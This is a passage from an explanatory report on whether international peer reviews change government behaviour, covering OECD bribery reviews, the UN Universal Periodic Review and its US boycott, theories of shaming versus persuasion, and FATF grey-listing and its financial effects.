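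Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022), in *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why*, studied 516 of these reviews to see whether donors manipulated them. They found no sign that donors obtained friendly examiners, such as strategic allies, but donors had some influence over which recipient country the reviewers visited. A donor that steers reviewers towards a well-run program may get a better report than it deserves.

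Iannantuoni and colleagues did not test whether donors carried out the recommendations, and noted that researchers had paid little attention to how the reviews shape aid policy. Jongen found that much depended on political will, and cites a study of South Korea's adoption of the committee's principles that found the same.

The environmental reviews raise a similar problem. Lehtonen, the former member of the OECD's environmental review committee, wrote an earlier article about them in 2005, subtitled "Accountability (f)or learning?", a pun on the tension between blaming a government and helping it. Because these reviews judge a country mainly against its own objectives, a good result may also mean that the objectives were modest. For both aid and the environment, the evidence that reviews change policy comes mainly from participants' accounts of what they learned. This evidence is much weaker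 than that from the bribery studies, but it does not show that the effects are smaller.

### What the American pause did to the group

According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting foreign bribery* (2026), the convention's parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024. But 16 of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind. New criminal sanctions against individuals also fell from about 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year afterwards.

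The United States accounts for a large share of the total. Between 1999 and 2020 it obtained 277 criminal convictions for foreign bribery, compared with 113 for Britain, France and Switzerland together, according to OECD figures cited by LexBlog. It banned foreign bribery in 1977, then lobbied for the convention so that its companies would not be the only ones facing a ban. American prosecutors also gave the reviews some of their force, because a company whose own government did nothing could still face charges in the United States.

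On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the 1977 law, citing American economic and national security. At the group's meeting a month later, American delegates explained the order and other countries expressed concern. The group asked the United States to report back in June. At the same meeting, it agreed on a stronger response to Norway and Spain, which was to send letters to their ministers, but those letters concerned recommendations that had been outstanding for years, while the pause was only weeks old.

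The Justice Department ended the pause early, in June, and issued new guidelines. Ethixbase360's *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar* notes that this coincided with the group's June meeting. The timing is weak evidence that peer pressure worked, because the department had been conducting its own review and the guidelines did not remove the main objection. They direct prosecutors to consider American economic and security interests when choosing cases, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) contrasts with Article 5, the same provision over which the group had criticized Britain.

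American enforcement has not stopped. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that two former company executives pleaded guilty that month to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America. The group has also kept up its pressure on other countries. In June 2025 it sent a high-level mission to Switzerland to urge it to raise fines on companies and protect whistleblowers.

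But it has become harder for delegates to tell a reluctant finance ministry that every serious country keeps economic interests out of bribery cases. The group also has little leverage over a large state that is willing to put up with criticism. Drago Kos acknowledged this limit in 2015, when he chaired the group, saying that its members were sovereign states and "we cannot literally force them to do anything". He later joined other former officials in a letter of protest to the US Attorney General.

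## Do governments act on criticism from other governments at the UN Universal Periodic Review?

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) covers far more than the OECD's bribery group but has much weaker means of pressing governments to act. It examines the whole human rights record of all 193 UN members, and any member can criticize any other. Reviewers can't order a repeat evaluation or send a mission to a reluctant minister, so any government that acts on the criticism does so without a formal threat.

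In 2006, the UN created the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, to replace a commission that had lost its credibility. It then set up the review. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, complained that states joined the commission to shield themselves from criticism or to criticize others. He hoped that putting every state through the same peer review would reduce this kind of politics.

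### One recommendation, from the floor to the next cycle

A state comes up for review every four and a half to five years. Three documents describe its record beforehand, as Lane (2026) explains in *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*. The government writes a national report. The UN human rights office prepares the other two, a compilation of findings from other UN bodies and a summary of submissions from civic groups and national human rights institutions.

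Suppose a country has no law against domestic violence. Its national report describes a new telephone helpline. The UN compilation includes an expert committee's request for a law, and the third document includes a women's group's complaint that the police send victims home. A Chilean diplomat in Geneva reads all three documents and may also meet the women's group, because civic groups brief delegations about a month before the reviews.

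The review itself is a three-and-a-half-hour meeting. The government has 70 minutes to present its report and answer questions, and the other states share 140 minutes. According to the foreword to Lane's book, about 105 states make recommendations in an average review, so each has at most 80 seconds. In that time, the Chilean diplomat can praise the helpline and recommend making domestic violence a crime. The government doesn't have to answer directly. In the early years, many governments replied to questions in batches and did not address most of the issues.

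Three states, drawn by lot, then prepare a report that lists the recommendations. The government can't remove Chile's recommendation, but it can choose to support it or "note" it. It has until a later session of the Council to decide. By supporting it, the government agrees to answer questions about it at the next review. Halfway through the cycle the government may report on its progress, but this is voluntary, and only 26 states have done so in all three completed cycles. The next national report should explain what the government did. If it did nothing, Chile or another state can make the same recommendation again, and usually nothing else happens.

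### How friends review each other

In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) tested whether the review was free of the politics Annan complained about. They graded 41,066 recommendations from its first 20 sessions by severity. At level 1, the reviewing state praises the state under review or asks it for almost nothing, such as sharing its best practices. At level 2, it asks for something general, and at level 3, it demands a change in behavior.

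Terman and Voeten then paired every state under review with every UN member that could have commented on it, which gave about 58,000 pairs. The potential reviewer made a recommendation in only a quarter of these. States that comment may differ from those that stay silent, so the statistical model estimated both whether a state commented and how severe its comments were. Terman and Voeten measured closeness mainly by how similarly two states voted in the UN General Assembly, but also recorded military alliances, arms sales and aid.

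States commented more often on friendly governments but made milder recommendations to them. When voting similarity rose by one standard deviation, average severity fell by 0.13 points on the three-point scale, equivalent to making 13 out of every 100 recommendations one level milder. A formal alliance reduced severity by a further 0.04 points. Aid donors were also gentler with the states that received much of their aid.

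At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated the government on its record. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called the country a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and also a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. A popular uprising overthrew Tunisia's president less than three years later.

France's choice of subjects fits a wider pattern. Terman and Byun (2022) found in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* that governments raise the most sensitive subjects, such as torture and political repression, mainly with their adversaries, and keep to safer ones with their friends. Governments' responses to recommendations suggest which subjects are safe. Terman and Voeten found that governments were 10 percentage points more likely to accept recommendations about women, children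 and trafficking than others of similar severity, and less likely to accept those about torture, killings and the death penalty. A friendly government can therefore make demanding recommendations on a safe subject while avoiding the one that the government under review fears.

*State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that, despite political bias, the recommendations states receive reflect how well they respect human rights.

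### Why a friend's criticism may carry more weight

Allies sometimes criticize each other. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations of the highest severity from a military ally of the state under review, and 339 from one of its arms suppliers.

They then looked at how governments responded, comparing recommendations of the same severity on the same broad subject and allowing for lasting differences between states. A one-standard-deviation rise in voting similarity increased the chance of acceptance by six percentage points, or by eight among the most demanding recommendations. Recommendations from an arms supplier were five percentage points more likely to be accepted.

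Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government expects criticism from its enemies and can dismiss it as hostility. A friend has little to gain from criticizing and risks causing offence, so its criticism is probably sincere. The government then has to consider whether ignoring the criticism will damage a relationship it needs. On this view, bias makes criticism from friends rarer but more informative, because if every state criticized every other equally, a government would learn less about which of its partners actually minded its conduct.

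This mechanism is closer to conditionality with an unstated condition than to shaming before world opinion. But the evidence that governments respond because they depend on the critic is mixed. If dependence were the reason, aid should matter a great deal, yet its effect appears in only some versions of the analysis and disappears among the most demanding recommendations. The effect of alliances disappears once the analysis includes voting similarity. Voting similarity is the most reliable predictor, but it doesn't measure dependence, because two governments that vote alike may simply agree on what is reasonable to ask.

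The comparison is also rough. Terman and Voeten call the recommendations they compare "substantively identical", but they sorted them into only eight subjects and three levels of severity. One state might recommend higher pay for judges and another might recommend dismissing judges who jailed an opposition leader, and both could count as severe recommendations about justice. Friendly states may be better at choosing recommendations that the government finds acceptable. Terman and Voeten also point out that governments ask friendly states to take part in their reviews, so the two governments may have agreed on some recommendations beforehand. In those cases, acceptance would show cooperation between the two governments and no influence by the critic.

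### What it costs to accept

Belarus once accepted a recommendation from Peru to make all forms of violence against women a crime, but only noted an almost identical one from Brazil. It can hardly have planned to carry out one and not the other, so its answers must have depended at least partly on which country was asking, or on something like careless drafting. They are therefore weak evidence of what Belarus intended to do.

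This strengthens the objection to Terman and Voeten's study that governments risk very little by accepting a recommendation, since nobody punishes a state that accepts one and then ignores it. Acceptance is also a poor guide to how well a state respects human rights. In the three completed cycles, governments accepted between 73 and 75 percent of all recommendations. The Western group, made up mostly of established democracies, accepted 67 to 70 percent, while African states accepted 76 to 80 percent.

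Governments reject many recommendations, which suggests that accepting one has drawbacks for them. In Lane's figures, they rejected almost half of the recommendations that asked for a specific action, and the share they accepted fell slightly, from 56 percent in the first cycle to 52 percent in the third. They were about as unwilling to accept recommendations that only asked them to consider something. To explain this, Lane cites McMahon and Ascherio, who found that many of these recommendations touched on deeply held beliefs. For example, Western states often asked African states to consider decriminalizing same-sex relations. Even agreeing to consider this could cause a government trouble at home, and it would later have to report its conclusion.

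Accepting a recommendation therefore has a political downside for a government, at least on contested subjects. Civic groups can quote the commitment back to it, and parliaments and courts sometimes use recommendations too. Terman and Voeten treat acceptance as a meaningful but not decisive sign of compliance, and they say they can't tell from their findings whether the review changes human rights practices. To find that out, researchers have to look at what governments did afterwards.

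### Who decides whether a government has acted?

Two studies have tried to measure, across many countries, how often governments implemented recommendations from the first cycle. The UPR Info study put the rate at 48 percent, and a study by the Universal Rights Group put it at 68 percent. Lane finds that the studies differ mainly in whose accounts they relied on.

| | UPR Info | Universal Rights Group |
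|---|---|---|
| Countries | 165 | 74 |
| Time since the review | About two and a half years | About four years |
| Who did most of the judging | Civic groups | The governments themselves, in their next national reports |
| Fully implemented | 18% | 48% |
| Partly implemented | 30% | 20% |

The studies differ much more on full implementation than on the total. In Latin America and the Caribbean, UPR Info found that governments had fully implemented 12 percent of recommendations, while the Universal Rights Group found 53 percent. The extra year and a half gave governments time to finish some reforms. But governments also had an obvious interest in calling a half-finished reform complete, and the Universal Rights Group itself remarked that it would take a brave government to tell the UN it had implemented nothing.

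Lane averages the two studies and estimates that governments fully implemented 33 percent of recommendations and partly implemented 25 percent. This would be a good estimate if civic groups understated implementation by about as much as governments overstated it, but nobody knows whether they did. The studies also cover different sets of countries.

The figures are also old, and Lane knows of no study across several countries that measured implementation in the second or third cycle. The average state received 111 recommendations in the first cycle and 210 in the third, so Lane thinks it reasonable to expect the implementation rate to have fallen. Over the same period, the share of recommendations asking states to continue what they were already doing rose from 14 to 20 percent. Lane suggests that governments may have acted on earlier recommendations and needed only to keep going, but the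 rise could equally mean that reviewers had started asking for less.

Even a perfect count of implemented recommendations would not show that the review caused the reforms. Lane criticizes earlier research on this point, including a study that treated Nigeria's implementation of 45 percent of its recommendations as evidence that the review had contributed.

### Maternal deaths and wartime sexual violence

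A few researchers have looked for changes in people's lives instead of checking whether governments implemented the recommendations. *Universal Periodic Review recommendations and trajectories of maternal health*, a preprint from 2026, followed 89 countries that had at least 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 2005. It compared how fast each country's death rate fell up to 2023 with how many maternal health recommendations the country had received over three review cycles, adjusting for national income and a history of state fragility.

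Only 405 of the 41,733 recommendations that the 89 countries received concerned maternal health, or between four and five per country. Each additional one was associated with an additional fall of 0.24 percent a year in the maternal death rate, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.40 percent. For example, a country with 500 deaths per 100,000 births and a fall of 3 percent a year would have about 289 after 18 years. With one more recommendation, and a fall of 3.24 percent a year, it would have about 276. The share of births with a skilled attendant and the use of contraception also rose a little faster with each additional recommendation.

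There are good reasons to doubt that the recommendations caused the faster improvement. They went mainly to countries with higher death rates, which had more room to improve and may also have attracted more help from donors because of those rates. The study also measures improvement from 2005, three years before the first reviews. According to the abstract, the study's design rules out causal conclusions. Recommendations on abortion, family planning and sex education showed no association with faster improvement, but they tended to go to countries with fewer deaths, so this comparison is weak evidence too.

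Nearly every government wants fewer women to die in childbirth. Recommendations about sexual violence by a government's own soldiers are a harder test, because they are directed at the people who keep it in power. Dietrich and colleagues first compared each state's yearly scores for such violence before and after it received recommendations about it. They then matched states with similar histories of recommendations.

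The results were mixed at best and varied with the source of the scores. With the US State Department's reports, the first method linked recommendations to less violence and the second to more. The second method suggested a small fall in violence with the Human Rights Watch reports and a rise in most years with Amnesty International's. Dietrich and colleagues concluded that recommendations reduced the violence only in very limited contexts, and stress that the analysis is preliminary.

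One difficulty is that only 24 reviews, in 18 countries, took place while the state's forces were committing sexual violence in a conflict. Another is deciding which recommendations count. One database defines relevant recommendations so broadly that every state received one in every cycle, except Israel in 2008, which leaves almost no states without one for comparison. The scores also measure reported rather than actual violence, so they can rise if a review prompts human rights groups to look harder at a country, even if its soldiers behave as before.

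These two studies can't be compared directly, but their results differ as one would expect if reviews help mostly where a government already shares the aim. Schmidt's study of the review lottery suggests something similar, as it found more prosecutions of officials after a review but no fall in torture or political killings.

### When the United States stayed away

Until 2025, every state had taken part in the review, including North Korea, and only Israel had missed its scheduled date. Israel stayed away in January 2013 in protest at what it called bias against it, and returned nine months later.

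The United States took part in its reviews in 2010, 2015 and 2020. In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from the Human Rights Council, but leaving the Council does not exempt a UN member from review. *Concerns over USA's Engagement* (2025), by the UPR Project at BCU and UPR Academic Network, recorded that the government missed the deadline for its national report that August. The government also announced that month that it would not attend, and on November 7 its seat was empty. The Council adopted a decision on non-cooperation, urged the United States to return and moved the review to November 2026. NDTV's *US fails to appear for its mandatory UN human rights review* reported that China's representative deplored Washington's "lack of respect" for the process and that Cuba's representative said the American government was afraid of the result.

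After a year's delay, the United States again stayed away from its review on November 10, 2026, and became the first country to miss its review twice. It said that taking part would imply support for the Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026). The Council agreed without a vote to postpone the review until January 2027, according to Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026).

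The Council had little other guidance. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) points out that only one provision deals with states that don't cooperate. Once the Council has exhausted all efforts to encourage a state to cooperate, it will "address, as appropriate, cases of persistent non-cooperation". The provision doesn't define persistent non-cooperation or specify a penalty for it. There is also some disagreement about whether states have to take part. Human rights groups call the review mandatory, while UPR Info describes it as voluntary but thinks taking part brings obligations.

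Some rights groups want the Council to review the United States in its absence. Other governments had already prepared questions, including some about the death penalty and restrictions on abortion. But UN insiders worry about the precedent, according to NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026). If a review can go ahead without the state, other governments may stay away too, and civic groups would then present their evidence without the state there to hear it. UPR Info also opposes the idea, because the review is supposed to be a dialogue. ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), a statement by a group that supports human rights defenders, calls on the Council to scrutinize the United States more closely, whether or not the review goes ahead.

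Terman and Voeten's account helps explain why Israel came back and the United States, so far, has not. Israel relies heavily on a few allies, and it returned after months of diplomatic pressure. The United States relies much less on any single partner, and the rebukes from China and Cuba were the kind governments easily dismiss. Sustained criticism from close allies would test the theory better, although those allies have their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

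UPR Info proposes that a state which refuses its own review should be barred from taking part in other states' reviews until it has completed its own. No state has yet tried to criticize others while avoiding criticism itself, and this rule would at least prevent that. But it would put pressure only on a government that still wanted to use the review against its rivals, and the current American administration says it gives the Council no credibility.

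## Do reviews work by shaming governments or by changing officials' minds?

A government may accept criticism from a friendly state because it fears damaging the relationship or because its officials have decided the critic is right. The difference matters most after the review ends, when a government that only feared for its reputation has less reason to act on the criticism.

Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, separates the two explanations by whether taking part in an international body changes what officials want. If they change only their tactics, they have weighed advantages and disadvantages. Shaming works this way, though the penalty is social rather than financial. If the discussion changes what they want, Checkel calls it social learning.

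### Four reasons for the same promise

Suppose a government with no law against domestic violence promises one at its review. The head of its delegation may have been persuaded by the arguments that such a law is right. Or the delegation may have promised the law without considering the arguments, because modern states have such laws. Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, call this second process acculturation, in which people adopt the beliefs and behavior of those around them without assessing their merits or the material costs and benefits of conforming. Johnston (2001), in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, also treats persuasion and social influence as separate processes within socialization.

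The delegation may also make the promise out of shame. It may want to avoid looking bad in front of diplomats it will meet again next month, or expect newspapers and women's groups at home to report a refusal. Peer reviews differ in how much of each kind of pressure they exert. These differences seem to depend more on the procedures, and on whether participants accept being pressured, than on the subject or the organization in charge.

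Acculturation often appears as "public conformity without private acceptance". Goodman and Jinks look for this pattern because it helps to distinguish acculturation from persuasion, but it isn't part of their definition. Officials who begin by copying others can end up believing what they say.

These motives are hard to separate in real decisions. Goodman and Jinks discuss Brian Simpson's history of Britain and the Genocide Convention. In December 1948, the British attorney general urged the foreign secretary to vote for the convention, warning that Britain would otherwise be in "a minority consisting of the Slav States and South Africa" and would face criticism "both in the Assembly and at home". The attorney general also thought the criticism would be justified. Britain voted in favour, but its ministries were still arguing about ratification in 1960, mainly because of a dispute over extradition.

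Goodman and Jinks interpret this as acculturation, because British officials worried about their country's place in the world and spent little time on the merits of banning genocide, which they already accepted. But shame before peers and the public could also explain the telegram. The clearest difference between the two is that shaming needs a critic, or at least the prospect of one, while a government can copy its neighbours even if nobody has complained.

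### What a lottery revealed about diplomats' speeches

Ma and Schmidt tested whether being reviewed under the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) changes how diplomats talk. They used the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the UN's labour agency, which takes place each June in the same Geneva complex as the UPR. Many diplomats attend both. Because the UN drew lots for the order of the reviews, chance largely decided whether a country's review fell before or after a given conference.

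Ma and Schmidt collected 2,653 speeches from the conference's plenary debates between 2008 and 2022, although transcripts for three of those years are missing. Each country sends representatives of its government, workers and employers. Only the government has to answer for the country at the UPR, so Ma and Schmidt used the workers' and employers' speeches as a comparison group.

After their country's review, government delegates talked less about human rights relative to worker and employer delegates, the opposite of what we would expect if reviews socialize diplomats. In the main comparison, which covers speeches up to two years before or after a review, 16.2 percent of government speeches mentioned human rights before the review. Afterward, that share fell by 7.7 percentage points relative to workers and employers. Government speeches also contained about three fewer words from a list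 of 47 associated with human rights, relative to the same groups.

Ma and Schmidt call their explanation adaptation. Before a review, diplomats have to write a national report and prepare to defend it, so they adopt the language that the reviewers will expect. They also want to be consistent from one meeting to the next, so they use the same language at the labour conference. After the review, they no longer have a reason to use it. Ma and Schmidt doubt that the speeches were a deliberate attempt to influence the reviewers, because they have found no case in which anyone at a review cited one.

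The timing counts against lasting socialization. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, the introduction to a collection of studies on socialization, associates it with internalizing new roles or interests. We would not expect delegates who had internalized a concern for human rights to drop the subject so soon.

The size of the effect needs care, because workers and employers also changed how they spoke. The last column here adds the first two together:

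| Speeches compared | Change among workers and employers after the review | Change among governments relative to them | Governments' own change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three years of a review | +4.6 points | −6.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Within two years | +5.5 points | −7.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Within one year | +1.6 points | −8.6 points | −7.0 points |

Ma and Schmidt describe the fall as roughly half of the earlier rate, but in the two-year comparison governments' own mentions of human rights fell by only about 2 points. Most of the 7.7 points comes from workers and employers mentioning human rights more. The one-year comparison supports adaptation better, because nearly all of the change is among governments and adaptation should be strongest close to the review. But it is less precise, because it uses about half as many speeches.

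The design assumes that reviews don't affect workers and employers, so the rise among them is a problem. Unions may well quote a review's recommendations once they are public. If so, the relative figure reflects both governments losing interest and unions gaining a new argument, and the second would be a success for the review.

Ma and Schmidt also matched the names of more than 37,000 delegates to find out whether the same people attended both meetings. They conclude that the exposure of individual diplomats drives the effect, but their figures support this only weakly. Relative to workers and employers, mentions of human rights fell by 6.9 points where at least one government delegate attended both meetings and by 6.4 points where none did. Only the 6.9-point fall is statistically significant, but that group had twice as many speeches. Ministries' preparation for a review may therefore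 explain the change as much as the psychology of the diplomats who attend it.

The study is an early working paper, and Ma and Schmidt are still considering a rival explanation, which is that governments may feel less need to raise human rights at a labour conference once they have dealt with the subject elsewhere.

The design would also miss slow change. A country's diplomats review other states while they wait for their own turn, so even the delegates who spoke before their country's review had probably seen many other reviews. If years of taking part gradually changed diplomats everywhere, their speeches would change both before and after their own reviews, and the comparison would not detect it. The speeches also reveal little about specialists in a justice ministry, who may work on human rights reports for a decade and never address a labour conference. But the study does show, fairly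 convincingly, that a single review does not make government delegates noticeably keener on human rights for the next year or two.

### What the participants think they learned

Diplomats who take part in the UPR don't think it teaches them much either. Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, compared the UPR with the UN treaty bodies, committees of independent experts that examine how states carry out each human rights treaty. The treaty bodies do external monitoring, but their procedure is much like the UPR's.

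Carraro surveyed participants and interviewed 40 people. Most UPR respondents thought it exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and slightly fewer said the same of public pressure. Just over 40 percent thought it produced that much mutual learning, and no interviewee named learning as one of its successes. By contrast, a majority thought the treaty bodies produced learning to a large extent or completely, but only a little over a third thought they generated that much public pressure.

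Interviewees attributed the difference to who makes the recommendations. Each UPR recommendation is listed with the name of the state that made it, so rejecting it means refusing a particular government. A diplomat contrasted this with turning down an expert: "it is Germany, it is the USA". Another interviewee said that a government with little interest in human rights treats a treaty body's examination as an academic exercise and forgets it on leaving the room. The UPR also makes it easier for civic groups to find out what their government accepted.

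But officials can hardly learn where their country's problems lie from a review whose political recommendations obscure them. One interviewee suggested taking the names off the UPR reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respected human rights more. The interviewee expected readers to choose the wrong country, but thought they would choose correctly if they read the treaty bodies' reports instead.

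The best example of learning in Carraro's interviews also concerns language. One interviewee said that the treaty bodies had helped to change how people talk about disability, so that "persons with a disability" replaced older terms that had been almost universal a decade before. A comparison of speeches shortly before and after a review would miss a change like that, which takes place over many years among people who work on the subject. But Carraro's study doesn't show that the treaty bodies caused the change, since disability campaigners wanted it too.

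The treaty bodies' good marks may be somewhat inflated, because the respondents included the experts who sit on the committees, who were in effect rating their own work. When Carraro asked whether the treaty bodies' recommendations were practical, 77 percent of committee members answered "to a large extent" or "completely", compared with 53 percent of diplomats. Carraro doesn't give the same breakdown for learning, but the experts may have been generous there too.

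Carraro concludes that states willing to improve get more from the treaty bodies, while reluctant ones need the UPR's pressure, and that theories based on enforcement explain the results better than the alternatives. Jongen reaches a similar conclusion about the OECD's bribery reviews, where learning helped mainly once a government had decided to act. The same pattern appears in two different fields, although both studies rely on participants' opinions.

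### Can insincere promises become sincere?

North Korea accepted none of the recommendations at its first UPR and more than 100 at its second. One of Carraro's interviewees called this "huge progress". A sceptic would call it a clear case of public conformity without private acceptance, since accepting a recommendation does not by itself change how the state treats prisoners.

Goodman and Jinks think that insincere promises can still lead to real change. Campaigners at home can demand that the government keep its promise, and a government that publicly breaks one invites more criticism than one that never made it. People also find it uncomfortable to keep saying what they don't believe, and some come to believe it. Finally, ratifying a treaty may impress other states at first, but once they notice that many governments ratify and do nothing, they expect a law, and later they expect the government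 to enforce it.

Deliberation may need time to work, because states that must keep explaining themselves in public may eventually feel bound by their own explanations. Goodman and Jinks suggested in 2005 that building a durable human rights culture might take another 20 to 40 years. Ma and Schmidt's results are evidence against a faster version of the argument, in which diplomats come to believe what they have told reviewers. The results don't test the slower version, which depends on campaigners and rising expectations.

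### When shaming backfires

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that shame is a powerful motive but often backfires. When outsiders appear to condemn a society's customs, people are likely to take the criticism as contempt, and may respond with anger, denial or deliberate defiance of the critics' norms. Snyder is describing emotions within a group, so the danger extends beyond an offended president to a public that may feel insulted and rally behind the criticized practice.

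This helps explain why recommendations about same-sex relations are so contentious at the UPR. Critics can present a Western government's request to decriminalize them as an attack on the nation, whereas few people would see a request for more midwives that way. A leader who wants to mobilize the public against foreigners may even welcome criticism from a rival state.

There is little evidence that UPR reviews commonly produce such a backlash. Schmidt's study of the review lottery did not find more abuse in review years, as it might have if backlash were common, though improvement in some countries could be hiding a backlash in others. Carraro's interviewees described the UPR as constructive and said that states seldom treated each other harshly. This politeness may make an angry response less likely, but it also gives governments less to be ashamed of.

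### Where each explanation fits

Persuasion is most plausible when officials are new to a subject and have few powerful groups at home to answer to. Checkel compared how Germany and newly independent Ukraine responded to the Council of Europe's norms on citizenship and minority rights. Persuasion explained more in Ukraine, where power was centralized and many officials were novices, while calculation explained more in Germany, which had long-established institutions and many competing groups. Checkel presented the comparison as a test of plausibility, and two countries are too few to establish a rule. But the comparison suggests that a review is more likely to change officials' minds before a country's policy has settled.

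Acculturation fits reforms that other states can easily see, such as ratifying a treaty or adding a right to the constitution. It is a weaker explanation for what happens in police stations and prisons, where governments expect less scrutiny.

Shame before peers works best on a government that values the critic's goodwill, and only if the officials who feel it can act on the criticism. A diplomat in Geneva may be embarrassed but have no influence over the interior ministry. Shame before the public can put pressure on that ministry, because ministers worry about newspapers and elections, but only if the public agrees with the foreign critics. Where most people side with the government, publicity can make reform harder.

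## Does FATF grey-listing work through money lost or money feared?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. It is probably the review body most likely to make a country lose business, because its listings are public and its main supporters, the United States, Britain and the EU, dominate world finance. Lost business hurts banks and exporters, which can press a finance ministry to act, whereas embarrassment at a review often affects only the diplomats who attend. Researchers who have looked for outflows of money from grey-listed countries disagree about how large they were, or whether there were any, although many officials and scholars assume, given FATF's powerful supporters and public listings, that the grey list works by driving money away.

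### From a poor evaluation to the grey list

The G7 set up FATF in 1989. Its standard is a set of 40 Recommendations. Among other things, countries must make terrorist financing a crime and require banks to find out who really owns an account and to report suspicious transactions. More than 200 jurisdictions take part, most of them through one of nine regional bodies modelled on FATF.

FATF's peer reviews, called mutual evaluations, follow the usual sequence of an expert visit, a draft report and a plenary debate. FATF assesses "effectiveness" as well as laws, but by effectiveness it mostly means that the authorities investigate, prosecute and seize assets. That is closer to compliance than to a reduction in money laundering.

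A country with poor results has some time to improve before FATF lists it. Iraq's evaluation dates from November 2024, and FATF grey-listed the country in June 2026. When a country is listed, its government makes a "high-level political commitment" to an action plan with deadlines. Iraq's plan has nine items, one of which is to pursue more money laundering cases and review the sentences. FATF updates its lists every February, June and October. Once it judges that a country has substantially completed its plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms have begun and are likely to last. If they confirm this, the plenary removes the country from the list.

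A country that misses its deadlines does not automatically face a heavier penalty. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023. All their deadlines have expired, and FATF has encouraged both to continue their reforms.

FATF's June *grey list* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions. On October 30, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). That left 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

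The black list, officially "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial transactions. For Myanmar it asks for enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and payments. It asks for neither measure for grey-listed countries. FATF asks governments to consider its findings when they assess risk, but it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. If grey-listing costs a country money, it is because banks, investors or other governments did more than FATF asked.

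FATF's fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. The plenary adopted the first two reports that October (FATF, 2025). Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in February (FATF, 2026), and reports on Canada and Türkiye in June. FATF now gives each country a roadmap of key actions to complete within three years (FATF, 2026). It also puts more weight on how well controls work in practice, and making them work may be harder than passing laws.

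### How a listing could lead to a new law

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that FATF's list works through banks and investors. Suppose FATF lists a small country whose banks send and receive dollars through a large bank in New York. The New York bank takes the listing as a warning that these payments are risky and that its own regulator may ask about them. It closes some accounts, charges more for others or turns away new business. The local banks and the exporters who depend on them lose money and complain to the finance ministry. The ministry gets parliament to pass the laws FATF wants so the country can leave the list.

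Morse has evidence for the last step, in which governments change their laws. Listed countries criminalized terrorist financing faster, and in the Philippines and Thailand industry groups and policymakers pushed for reform because they feared the list. But listing also brings an action plan, deadlines, regular progress reports and a public label, any of which might lead a government to legislate faster even if no bank reacted. Market enforcement differs from these other pressures in the middle step, where money moves.

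Some of that movement may have more to do with law than with markets. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which takes account of FATF's. Banks in the EU must make extra checks on transactions involving those countries (The Brussels Times, *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria*, 2026). A bank that drops a customer to avoid the cost of those checks is responding to European law as well as to its own view of the risk.

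Since June 30, 2026, Britain no longer automatically requires enhanced checks when a country is on FATF's grey list, only when it is on the black list (HM Treasury, *Money Laundering Advisory Notice*, 2026). British banks must still make such checks wherever they judge the risk to be high. Researchers could use this change to compare British and EU banks. If British banks' business with grey-listed countries recovers while EU banks' business does not, legal duties probably caused much of the original loss.

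### Does money leave a listed country?

Morse looked for financial losses in quarterly Bank for International Settlements data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what banks owe to parties in other countries. Morse found that these liabilities were about 14 percent lower when a country was on the list, after accounting for lasting differences between countries, trends over time and economic conditions such as inflation and debt.

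The percentage comes from a coefficient of −0.157. This does not mean a fall of 15.7 percent, because the analysis used the natural logarithm of liabilities. A difference between two logarithms corresponds to a ratio between the original amounts. To find the ratio, we raise e, about 2.718, to the power of the coefficient:

e^(−0.157) ≈ 0.855

A country that would otherwise have had $100 million in liabilities would have about $85.5 million while on the list, or 14.5 percent less.

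Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) reran the analysis and found that the result depended on which countries were in it. The original model dropped any country in any quarter for which even one of the economic figures was missing. Of the 47 countries that FATF had listed during the period, only ten remained, along with 39 that it had not listed. Case-Ruchala and Nance then tried other versions:

| Version of the analysis | Listed countries | Observations | Coefficient | Change in liabilities |
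|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 10 | 656 | −0.157 | −14.5% |
| Same countries, without the economic figures | 10 | 656 | −0.148 | −13.8% |
| All countries with data on liabilities, without the economic figures | 47 | 2,680 | −0.029 | −2.9% |
| Most countries, with missing economic figures estimated | 37 | 2,500 | +0.047 | +4.8% |

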